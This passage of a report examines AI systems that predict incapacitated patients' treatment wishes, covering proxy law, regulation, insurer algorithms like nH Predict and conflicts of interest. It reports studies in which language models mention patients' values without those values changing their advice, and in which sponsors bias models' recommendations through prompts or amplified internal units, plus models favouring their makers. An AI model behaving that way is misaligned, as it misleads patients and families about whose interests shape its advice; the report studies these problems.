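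This is a good criticism of tests that allow only yes or no answers. If a woman wants her sons to decide, neither answer represents her view. But a system that assumed every Chinese patient held Confucian views would judge individuals by their group, as the postcode predictor does. Ahmad thinks models built on the patient's own data would do much better. Asking each person who should decide, and counting "my family" as a possible correct answer, would be better than inferring the answer from religion or ancestry.

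Patients can also be worse off if their values differ from a model's defaults. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how far four language models changed their medical advice when a patient stated a preference. It used one case of cancer and one of chest discomfort. Each case ended with either one of 12 statements of preference, such as valuing quality of life over length, or a note that the patient had expressed no preference. Each model then rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

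When the patient had stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Stating a preference moved the ratings by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. The choice of model could therefore matter more than what the patient said. When a statement implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

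Every answer from all four models acknowledged the patient's values. Making GPT-5.2 list those values before reasoning did not make its advice more responsive to them. Making it score each treatment against them helped slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Basu did not establish how much the advice should have changed. The same treatment for chest discomfort may still be best for someone who dislikes side effects. The models also rated their own advice, answered each prompt only once, and are old by late-2026 standards. The results therefore don't show that the models gave bad advice, but they do show that a family should not take an explanation that mentions the patient's values as evidence that those values affected the answer. Developers of a predictor could check this by changing only the patient's stated values and seeing whether the prediction changes when it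 should.

### How much accuracy each position needs

Supporters of giving predictions to a human proxy require the least accuracy. In 2024 Earp and colleagues thought a predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than proxies. Critics replied that this ignores the data security, staff training and time a predictor would require. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argued that a predictor must clearly outperform proxies if hospitals use it to question proxies' judgment or settle family disputes. In 2026 Earp and colleagues answered that even an equally accurate predictor might be faster, ease the burden on relatives, and use evidence from recent weeks when the proxy hadn't seen the patient. But they agreed that a large gain in accuracy would be the strongest reason to use one.

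A predictor that only advises should be judged by how often the daughter is right after seeing its prediction. If its prediction is used as the default, the predicted refusals themselves must be reliable. The predictor in the invented hospital, whose "no" answers are right half the time, would fall well short of the 75% threshold in the feeding-tube case. A hospital that wants to use defaults should therefore publish how often predicted refusals are correct for each group of patients it serves.

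The argument for appointing an AI system doesn't require it to be more accurate than a relative. But if the librarian's proxy would otherwise be a stranger, she should compare the system with what a stranger could do, including looking up the most common answer. If the system is no more accurate than that after six years of conversation, it has learned little that is useful for the decision. Rzepinski and colleagues would require certainty that a prediction matches the patient's preferences, a standard that would also disqualify every human proxy, including her brother.

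No accuracy figure would persuade people who think that only humans should decide because someone must answer for the decision. They should still be willing to say how many more mistakes this would lead to. If human proxies were right for 68 patients in 100 and an AI system for 90, leaving the decision to humans would give 22 more patients in every 100 a treatment they would not have chosen. If the AI system were right for 70, the difference would be two patients. Someone could reasonably accept two more mistakes but not 22.

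To satisfy those who would rather help people state their own wishes, a predictor would have to be more accurate than relatives and also guide doctors better than an advance directive that took the same time to prepare.

### A study that would tell the positions apart

Researchers could recruit older patients waiting for major heart surgery, along with the proxies they would choose. Some of these patients will lose capacity temporarily. Half of the patients would give a recorded two-hour interview. The other half would spend two hours planning their care with a trained nurse, with their proxy present, and write a directive. All the patients would then respond to ten treatment dilemmas after hearing the odds of success. Their options would include trying a treatment for a few days or leaving the decision to their family. Some dilemmas would involve treatments that had not come up in the interview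 or planning session.

The proxies would predict these answers without seeing them. Those in the planning group would use the directive and what they had heard. The other proxies would first record their own view and reasons. Researchers would then randomly give them no further information, the most common answer among similar patients, dated passages from the interview, or a prediction with the passages it was based on. In a few dilemmas, researchers would deliberately make the prediction wrong. Participants would have agreed beforehand to some deception, and no real treatment would depend on their answers.

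If predictions helped proxies more than the passages or the most common answer did, that would support using them as advice. If the directive helped just as much as the predictions, planning would be a better use of time. If the predictor did well on the unfamiliar treatments, and proxies lowered accuracy by overruling it, the case for letting people appoint an AI system would be stronger. If proxies often followed wrong predictions, Starke and Jox would be right that advice tends to become the decision.

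The patients could also say how many more wrong decisions in 100 they would accept to have their proxy decide instead of the AI system. If most would accept 20 more, the case for human decisions would rest on what patients want as well as on philosophical argument. Patients who lost capacity and recovered would answer the dilemmas again without seeing their earlier answers, so that researchers could tell whether a prediction had been wrong from the start or the patient had changed their mind.

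Such a study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 68% to 78%, researchers would need about 310 independent answers in each group. If each pair gives ten answers with a correlation of 0.2, those ten carry about as much information as 3.6 independent answers, so nearly 90 pairs per group would be enough. Checking the result separately for a minority community would take about the same number of additional pairs from that community.

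Researchers could partly answer Moin's objection by also recruiting people who have nobody to appoint, while they still have capacity. A doctor who had never met them would take the proxy's place. This would provide real answers from people like the librarian, who are at high risk of becoming unrepresented. It would reveal less about the man who arrives unconscious with no papers, since people who avoid hospitals and officials are unlikely to volunteer for a study.

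## What the law of powers of attorney and guardianship requires of a proxy

The librarian could not appoint her AI system as her proxy today, even if such a study found that it decided better than any stranger would. American and English statutes reserve that role for humans and, for some kinds of decision, companies and other organisations, so an AI system does not qualify. The system could still affect her care or her money if a company held the legal authority and used the system to exercise it, or if a human proxy relied on the system's advice.

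### Who can hold the role

The newest American law on medical decisions is also the clearest. In Delaware's version of the Uniform Law Commission's model Act, an appointed agent is "an individual", which means an adult or a minor whom the law treats as an adult. The Act's wider term, "person", includes businesses, charities and government agencies, but the Act does not use it for appointed agents. Therefore, neither an AI system nor the company that runs it can be someone's health-care agent. The Utah Legislature's *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025) contains the same rule.

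Delaware's version of the Uniform Health Care Decisions Act took effect on 30 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 93* (2025), and Utah's on 1 January 2026. Oklahoma adopted its version in May 2026, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Roe Praises Signing of Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026).

The rules for financial decisions are looser. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law for financial powers that most states have adopted, allows any "person" to be an agent, including a corporation or other legal or commercial entity. A bank can therefore be an agent, but an AI system cannot, because American law does not currently treat it as an entity with its own rights and duties.

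Guardianship laws often use the word "person" too. The Colorado General Assembly's *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2025), a bill based on another national model, defines a guardian as a "person," a term that again includes businesses. A company could therefore become the guardian of a patient who could not have appointed it as a health-care agent. The difference makes some sense because a judge chooses a guardian and can supervise it afterwards.

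In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act allows only an individual aged 18 or over to hold a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. For property and financial affairs, the person granting the power may instead appoint a trust corporation, a company that meets legal requirements for managing other people's property. The same rules apply to the deputies whom the Court of Protection appoints.

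### What the librarian could do instead

Suppose the librarian lives in Utah and signs a document naming her AI system as her agent. Clinicians may assume that a directive is valid unless they have good cause to think otherwise, and here they would have good cause because the agent is not an individual. The decision would then pass to a default surrogate, probably her estranged brother.

She can prevent that, because Utah lets anyone disqualify a relative in a signed document. Even someone who no longer has the capacity to make a directive can disqualify a relative by clearly communicating that the relative should not decide. If nobody else is available, the clinician in charge may designate a willing physician who is not treating her, provided the hospital's ethics committee agrees. The clinician must tell her who the physician is and that she may object.

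That physician would have to follow her directions and known wishes, so her six years of conversation with her AI system could have legal effect. Delaware defines a health-care instruction as a direction that indicates a person's goals, preferences or wishes about treatment, "whether or not in a record". If the librarian plainly told the system that she would refuse a ventilator, that statement might count as an instruction. Utah also forbids anyone to reject a directive solely because it is electronic. The physician might therefore have to follow what she told the system, but not what the system infers from it.

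She could try to close that gap by writing in her directive that her proxy must do whatever the system decides. Utah requires proxies to follow the directions in a directive, so read literally, the sentence would create an AI proxy. A court could instead treat it as an attempt to appoint something the Act excludes. That seems the better reading, because otherwise people could avoid the rule that only individuals can be agents by adding one sentence. It would be safer for her to ask her proxy to read what the system finds in her conversations and take it seriously.

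Utah's statute may require a proxy to use an AI system if one is available, because proxies must follow wishes that are "known or reasonably ascertainable". If a hospital had a tool that could find a patient's old emails about ventilators in a minute, a proxy would have trouble defending a refusal to use it. A prediction based on similar people is evidence about what the patient might have wanted, not a wish that anyone can ascertain. The statute therefore gives more support to Marchegiani's retriever than to a population predictor.

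Some rules apply regardless of what the patient is predicted to want. *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reports that Oklahoma prohibits withholding food and liquids necessary to sustain life unless the patient specifically directed it in an advance directive. The woman with the stroke wrote no directive. If the rule covers tube feeding, as it appears to, her daughter could not refuse the tube in Oklahoma, even if she clearly remembers her mother's remarks and a predictor gives a high probability that she remembers them correctly.

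### What a proxy owes the person

A proxy is usually a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for another. Utah imposes this duty on appointed agents and default surrogates. They must follow the person's directive and other known wishes, and may decide by the person's best interests only when they can't find out what the person wanted. In judging those interests, they must give "primary consideration" to what the person communicates now, including through gestures and expressions.

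Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, someone who holds a financial power must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the reasonable expectations of the person who granted it, as far as the holder knows them. Unless the document says otherwise, the holder must also be loyal, competent and careful, and keep records of money received and spent. English attorneys and deputies must act in the best interests of the person they represent, help that person take part in the decision, and consult those close to that person where practicable.

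The table compares what these laws provide for a human proxy with the position of an AI system.

| | Human proxy | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The person signs a power of attorney, a statute ranks relatives, or a court makes the choice | No valid route, although a company that runs one may hold some financial powers and guardianships |
| Scope | The document, statute or court order sets the limits | The operator's settings limit what it does, but it has no legal authority of its own |
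| Loyalty and care | Owes both, and a court can enforce them | Owes neither; its operator may owe them |
| Duty to consult the person | Must take account of what the person says or shows now, and in England must encourage the person to take part | Has no duty, and can use only what someone enters or a device records |
| Records | Must usually record financial transactions; health-care agents often have no similar duty | Can log every input and output, if the operator keeps the logs |
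| Revocation | The person can revoke the appointment while able to make that decision | Holds no appointment to revoke; the person can forbid a proxy to use it |
| Removal | A court can end the proxy's authority | The operator can switch it off, whether or not that helps the person |
| Liability | May have to repay losses from a breach, though the law often protects health-care decisions made in good faith | Cannot pay; the injured person must sue a company, hospital or human user |

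An AI system could keep better records than many human proxies. It could log every question a doctor entered and every answer it gave, while a daughter may remember only that she had a difficult telephone call. But the log would not by itself explain the system's answers, and the operator would control it.

In Utah, a person can revoke a proxy's appointment by any act that clearly shows the intention to do so, including a remark to a nurse, unless a court or an authorised professional has found that the person lacks the capacity to revoke it. An appointment can also end automatically. If a woman has appointed her husband and either of them files for divorce, his appointment ends unless her directive provides otherwise. This rule is based on the assumption that she would no longer want him to decide. No similar rule applies when a company changes hands or replaces the model behind its AI system,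 though either event could matter as much. Someone who gives a company a financial power of attorney should therefore state in the document which changes will end it.

Utah also restricts some decisions based on how the person behaves now. If someone with a long-term disability has used a ventilator or feeding tube without objecting, a proxy generally cannot agree to withdraw it. Exceptions include cases where the person authorised withdrawal in an instruction, or has suffered a major decline and is not expected to recover from it. The exception for decline does not apply if the person has shown, even without words, that they want the treatment. A predictor that worked only from old letters could easily miss such signs and recommend an unlawful withdrawal.

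Similar limits apply to decisions about where a person lives. A Utah proxy cannot agree to a nursing-home stay intended to last more than 100 days if the person objects, unless her directive specifically authorised it. An accurate prediction that she would once have accepted the move would not replace that authorisation.

### A company that lets its software decide

A company can hold a financial power of attorney, so it could leave the daily work entirely to an AI system. Suppose the retired bus driver gives a trust company power over his savings before he develops dementia. The company's system pays his care-home fees, sells shares when his account runs low, and turns down his nephew's request for £5,000. In the United States, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act does not require an employee to approve each of these decisions.

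American commercial law already allows transactions of this kind. Jones, in *Old Days Are Dead and Gone*, cites a Texas statute that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can initiate an action without anyone reviewing it. Such a program is not an agent in the sense of a power of attorney. The company would hold the power and be responsible for what its software did, much as a bank is responsible for its automatic payments.

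The company's duties would still restrict how it used the system. It could not justify a missed care-home payment by saying that no employee knew about it. Under the model Act, it could grant the nephew's request only if the power of attorney expressly authorised gifts. Even if the bus driver had paid his nephew's rent for years, and an AI system correctly predicted that he would want to continue, the company could not make the gift without that authorisation. In the English case of 1816, however, a court approved payments to relatives through the same kind of reasoning about a person's wishes.

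As Jones recounts, in 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum described three stages by which AI could take over the work of a trustee, someone who manages property for others. In the first, a human makes the decisions with advice from a program. In the second, the program does nearly everything, and the human signs documents and steps in if someone sues. In the third, there is no human trustee. A company with a financial power of attorney could probably operate at the second stage now, if someone there supervised the system and could correct it. The law provides no direct way to reach the third stage.

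There may be an indirect one. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that existing bans on AI personhood do not address whether AI systems could run a company. If they could, the company would be a legal person, but nobody in charge of it could explain a decision to the bus driver's family. A court or regulator could still fine the company or order it to repay money, but that would do little for a family that wanted a decision changed that afternoon.

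Guardianship law leaves more room than power-of-attorney law for an AI system to make medical decisions. A judge in a state that allows corporate guardians could appoint a company for an unrepresented patient, and the company could use an AI system to decide about his ventilator. The system would then be his proxy in practice, though neither he nor the judge had appointed it. The judge could prevent this by asking the company which decisions a named human will make and writing the answer into the order.

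### Whether a human proxy can delegate to an AI system

A human who holds the authority might also want to delegate the work. The most developed law on this concerns trustees. For much of the twentieth century, American law discouraged trustees from delegating investment decisions. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 reversed this by allowing trustees to delegate investment and management functions, provided they take reasonable care in choosing someone suitable, setting the terms, and reviewing the work periodically.

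Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that these rules probably allow delegation to an AI system. The Act does not define "agent" or require an agent to be human, and courts have focused on how carefully the trustee chose and supervised the agent. A trustee would have to investigate the system's track record and data, specify which investments it may make, and check it again after updates. Palkowski acknowledges that trustees may struggle to show they chose carefully if they can't find out how the system reaches its decisions.

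The argument has a weakness because the Act also requires the agent to take reasonable care, and a trustee who follows the rules is generally not liable for the agent's decisions. This protects the trust's beneficiaries as long as they can sue the agent. If the agent were software, they could lose their claim against the trustee without gaining one against the agent. A court could avoid this by treating the company that supplies the system as the agent, or by treating the system as a tool and leaving the trustee fully responsible. Either approach fits the Act better than treating software as the agent, because software cannot perform the duty of care or pay damages for breaching it.

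Powers of attorney are stricter about delegation. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the holder of a financial power may delegate authority only if the document expressly allows it, although the holder can usually hire advisers and investment managers. A holder who carefully selects and monitors another "person" is not liable for that person's mistakes. Software is not a person, so a son who let a budgeting program spend his mother's money would probably remain liable for its mistakes as if they were his own. The Colorado bill similarly defines a guardian's "delegatee" as a person to whom the guardian has delegated powers, and makes that person subject to the guardian's duties.

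Health-care agents have even less freedom to delegate. Utah's list of their powers omits delegation, and if the person's wishes are unknown, the agent must decide according to their own "determination" of the person's best interests. The person may name an alternate in advance, but that alternate must also be an individual. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act's Code of Practice, attorneys are to carry out their duties personally, though they may take expert advice.

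None of this prevents the daughter in the feeding-tube case from using a predictor. In Utah she could get her mother's medical records and agree to their disclosure, so she could lawfully have a system analyse them. She would be exercising her authority if she read the prediction, compared it with what she knew about her mother, and decided, but she would be giving that authority away if she told the doctors to follow the system from now on and not to ring her.

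The weak default that Wendler describes, in which clinicians act on a prediction unless the family objects, is legally doubtful under these rules. Utah requires clinicians to comply with a proxy's decision, but if the daughter is available and says nothing, she has not made one. Emergency rules might let doctors treat her mother while they wait for an answer, but a legal basis for withholding a feeding tube is much harder to find. A hospital that wanted to use predictions this way should get the daughter's explicit agreement each time, which would turn the default into a recommendation.

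Human proxies can also be liable for physical harm that an AI system causes. Jones reports the view that a guardian who leaves someone in the care of a robot would be liable in negligence if it malfunctioned and injured the person. A guardian who had chosen a well-tested robot and checked on it regularly would have a good defence, since negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Jones also reports a recommendation that lawyers drafting a power of attorney ask clients whether they would accept care from an AI system. Lawyers could also ask whether clients would accept predictions from one.

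### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have explicitly excluded AI from legal personhood. AI Frontiers counts bills in 12 states since 2022, and by September 2026 four had become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). The Idaho law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and expressly does not change the legal status of existing companies.

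Tennessee's law contains a single rule, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. The original bill would also have defined "human being" and "life", but LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate removed those definitions. The House approved the measure by 93 votes to 2, and it became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

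The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one of these bills by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it was not in force that September. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June.

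These laws change little for proxies at present, because AI systems were already ineligible. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly affect judges, who might otherwise recognise AI personhood in a future case. This effect could matter most for statutes that allow any "person" to hold a financial power. The laws don't stop a company from holding such a power and using AI to exercise it.

As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) declares AI systems "nonsentient" and bars them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property, and serving as a company's officer, director or manager. It does not mention powers of attorney, although news reports widely described it as a ban on AI systems holding them. The reports were probably right about the result, because the personhood rule would keep an AI system from qualifying wherever the law requires a "person". The ban on AI managers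 would also rule out a company with no people in charge, but a company with human managers could still let its software decide which bills to pay.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, but no vote. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative term ends.

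The liability rules in Ohio's bill could affect families more than its rule on personhood does. Under the bill, harm from an AI system's output or recommendation is the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". The developer is liable only for defects in the system's design, construction or instructions. Suppose a hospital shows the daughter a wrong prediction and she relies on it to refuse the tube. The hospital would count as an owner, since the bill's definition covers anyone who operates a system, but the daughter might count as a user. She could then share liability with the hospital, even though the bill is meant to stop companies from blaming their software. The *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, has nearly the same wording. Both bills would be better if they exempted people who receive a recommendation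 as a patient's proxy from this liability.

Critics mostly object to the bills' permanence. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the bills expires or requires lawmakers to revisit it as the science of consciousness develops, and suggests a ten-year limit. AI Frontiers discusses an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable.

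An AI proxy with its own money could compensate a patient it had wronged, but it would also have a reason to protect that money when deciding for her. Requiring the operator to carry insurance would provide the compensation without giving the system a financial interest. Legislators can exclude AI systems from this role without settling whether AI can be conscious, because an AI system cannot at present answer to a court for its decisions.

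### How regulators would classify a preference predictor

A predictor that only advises a human doesn't need to qualify as a proxy, but it may need approval as a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A predictor's developer could argue that it is not a device because it only estimates what a patient wants. That argument would be weaker for a system that recommends whether to use a ventilator.

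Even software with a medical purpose can be exempt from device regulation under a 2016 act of Congress if it supports clinical decisions. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA issued revised guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A system that shows a doctor the dated emails behind its prediction is much more likely to qualify than a fine-tuned model that outputs only "70%".

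The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their families, so a developer who designs a predictor for the daughter can't rely on it. Yet giving her the prediction is the use with the strongest ethical support. The developer would have to argue that estimating a preference is not a medical purpose, or seek the FDA's authorisation.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also covers only products with a medical purpose. If a predictor has one, it faces stricter requirements. Software that informs treatment decisions normally falls at least into class IIa, a medium-risk category, and moves up to class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that helps decide whether to withdraw life support seems to meet that description, so an independent body would have to assess it before sale. In December 2025 the European Commission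 proposed changes to the regulation, including its rules for classifying software, so the tool's class could change.

A medical device that needs such an assessment and relies on AI is generally also a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and good-quality data. These duties have not started. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement to amend the Act shortly before most of its provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

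If a predictor is not a medical device, it could avoid the high-risk category. The Act's other high-risk uses include emergency triage and decisions about who qualifies for public health services, but not predicting a patient's preferences. A developer would then have a strong incentive to describe the product as a record of someone's values rather than a guide to treatment, even if hospitals used it in the same way.

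European data protection law is harder to avoid by relabelling the product. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a prediction that doctors almost always followed could count as the decision, even if a doctor formally approved it.

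The librarian could make an automated decision lawful by giving explicit consent in advance. But the regulation would then also give her the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. She could not use that right herself after a stroke, so somebody else would have to be able to use it for her.

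## When the developer or operator gains from the decision

Anyone contesting an automated decision made for the librarian would want to know who profited from it. If her brother were the proxy, this would often be easy to guess from whether he stands to inherit. When the proxy is an AI system, the hospital, insurer or company that operates it may gain from one answer and lose from another, and so may a relative who supplies its data.

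### Who gains from which answer

| Who runs the system or supplies its data | Answer that pays better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that receives a fixed sum per admission | Less treatment, earlier discharge | Every extra day is a cost |
| Hospital that charges by the day or procedure | More treatment | Every extra day is income |
| Insurer that collects a fixed premium | Less treatment, cheaper care | It keeps what it doesn't spend |
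| Care home with a flat daily fee | Staying in the home, with care that takes little staff time | An empty room earns nothing |
| Company that sells companionship by subscription | Longer life and continued use of the product | The subscription ends with the user |
| Company that sells advertising | Whatever the advertiser offers, such as a particular care home | The advertiser pays for the recommendation |
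| Heir who supplies letters and emails | Less treatment, cheaper care | More of the estate is left |

Operators can have opposite financial interests in the same patient. If the woman with the stroke lived for months on a feeding tube, one hospital would lose money and another would earn it, though her wishes would be the same in both. Heirs' financial interests differ too. For example, a nephew who lives rent-free in his uncle's house gains from every extra year his uncle lives.

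A developer or operator that gains from a decision will not necessarily act on that interest, and the profitable decision is sometimes also the right one. For example, an insurer saves money when a man who dreads hospitals goes home to die. Self-interest is most dangerous when there is little evidence of what the patient wanted, because a prediction near 50% can support either choice and nobody can show afterwards that the choice was wrong.

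### Bias without a false statement

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system estimates how likely each incapacitated patient is to want a ventilator, and recommends one if the estimate exceeds 50%. The hospital receives a fixed sum per admission. After a bad year, its managers raise the threshold to 60%. Of the next 1,000 patients, 120 have estimates between 50% and 60%. The system recommends against a ventilator for all 120, though it would have recommended one under the old threshold. The change does not affect the estimates, and a family that asked for the patient's estimate would get an honest answer.

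Suppose the estimates for these 120 patients average 55% and are well calibrated, so 66 want the ventilator and 54 do not. The old threshold would have led to wrong advice for 54 patients, and the new one leads to wrong advice for 66. Across all 1,000 patients, accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be attributed to chance in an annual report. If each course of ventilation costs the hospital $30,000, the new threshold saves up to $3.6 million.

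The managers could defend a threshold of 60%, which is correct for someone who thinks giving an unwanted ventilator is one and a half times as bad as withholding a wanted one (0.6/0.4). But if wrongly withholding treatment is three times as bad as wrongly giving it, as in the feeding-tube case, the system should recommend treatment whenever the estimate exceeds 25%. Choosing between these thresholds is a moral judgment, and a hospital that saves money by raising the threshold is poorly suited to make it.

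Selective data can have the same effect. Suppose the nephew who will inherit from the retired bus driver collects the emails for a personalised predictor. He includes the one about hating to have a machine breathe for him, which lowers the estimated probability that the driver wants a ventilator to 36%. Every email he supplies is genuine, but he leaves out one in which the driver told his sister that he would put up with a week on a ventilator if he was likely to recover. If someone who wants the ventilator is three times as likely to have written that email as someone who doesn't, including it would have raised the estimate to 63%.

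The wording of a summary can also influence the decision, since the same ventilator can be described as "a machine to keep him alive" or as "help with breathing while the antibiotics work". An operator can choose what happens if the family doesn't reply, and which language model to use. The models in Basu's tests differed widely in how aggressively they recommended treatment, so an insurer could lower its costs by picking a less aggressive one, without modifying it.

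The least visible choice is when to consult the system. Suppose a hospital asks for a prediction only when a family requests costly treatment. Of 100 such patients, 68 want the treatment, and the predictor is right for 70% of those who want it and 70% of those who don't. It will contradict about 43 of the families, and it will be wrong in about 20 of those cases. Although the predictor has no bias towards either answer, every decision it changes will go from treatment to no treatment, because the hospital never consults it when a family asks to stop treatment.

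### Algorithms that limit care after hospital

Nobody has yet used a preference predictor in this way, but American insurers have used algorithms to help decide how long to pay for care after a hospital stay. The best-known is nH Predict, from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that replaces the government's Medicare programme for many older Americans. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. It resembles a population predictor but estimates need instead of preference.

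Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 and seeks to represent other members of UnitedHealth's plans.

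Potter, a long-standing critic of the industry, also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target was an average over many patients, it left employees little room to disagree with the tool. Supporters of preference predictors promise that a human will weigh the output and decide, but an employer can undermine that safeguard through staff appraisals, without changing the software.

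The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is weaker. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't infer much from those 18 reversals about the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million denials by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about one denial in ten was reversed. An insurer that expects so few challenges loses little money by being wrong, and patients who lack capacity can't appeal unless someone does it for them.

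UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims, but Judge John Tunheim let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), both claims depend on plan documents in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about whether the company kept its promise that people would make the decisions, not whether it may use an algorithm.

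The same order, from March 2026, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much it expected to save on post-hospital care, and how it paid, appraised and disciplined the staff who recommended that care. The company did not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. The documents were a sensible place to look for a conflict of interest, since a savings forecast or bonus scheme can reveal a motive that the code would not. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company may have changed other policies in the same period.

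By September 2026 no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that members overpaid because their premiums covered human review they didn't get. In a *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because at the September hearing the court moved one deadline and invited the parties to propose changes to others.

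Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In another suit, plaintiffs allege that Cigna's PxDx system let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. Arguments over whether the Cigna case can proceed as a class action are scheduled to run until February 2027 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### State laws on coverage denials

Four states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska forbids using an algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires insurers to disclose their use of AI. Texas forbids the companies and staff who review claims to use an automated system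 to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect the tools. Maryland requires quarterly reports on whether AI played a part in denials. It also requires decisions to be based on the patient's own history and circumstances, not on group data.

Rules against using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision are easy to satisfy on paper, because a doctor who approves a list of denials in a few minutes has technically made each decision. The Texas rule is harder to evade. If lawmakers extended Maryland's ban on relying on group data to predictions of patients' wishes, it would rule out population predictors.

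None of these laws would apply to the hospital that raised its threshold to 60%, because they cover an insurer's refusal to pay for requested care. If a predictor persuades a daughter that her mother would not want a ventilator, nobody submits a claim, so there is no denial for a medical director to review or a commissioner to count. An insurer that ran the predictor itself could save as much this way as it does by denying claims, and its records would show only families declining treatment. The laws may also offer little protection to members of Medicare Advantage plans, since federal law overrides many state rules for those plans.

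### Whether language models favour a sponsor or their maker

A preference predictor built on a language model could favour someone's interests because its operator instructed it to, or because its training biased it towards them. Researchers have found stronger evidence of favouritism caused by operator instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat four experiments by Wu and colleagues on chatbots that have a commercial reason to recommend a sponsored product. Sponsorship again influenced the recommendations. A user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The paper argues that educating users would not solve the problem in those cases. A patient who lacks capacity could not use such a prompt herself. Her daughter could if she knew about it and was typing questions into a chatbot,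 but not if the hospital's system gave her a finished recommendation.

A sponsor can influence a model's recommendations without adding anything to the prompt, so someone who inspected the operator's written instructions would find nothing wrong. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) identifies units inside a model that affect how readily it recommends a particular brand, and proposes selling advertisers the right to have them amplified. The more the researchers amplified these units, the more prominent the brand became in the answers. The same method might also work for care options such as "hospice" or "intensive care", though the researchers did not test this.

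Loyalty to the developer seems weaker and less consistent. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. A score of 1 means a model always responded favourably about its own company and unfavourably about others, and −1 means the reverse. Some companies' models showed partiality, and xAI's scored 0.15.

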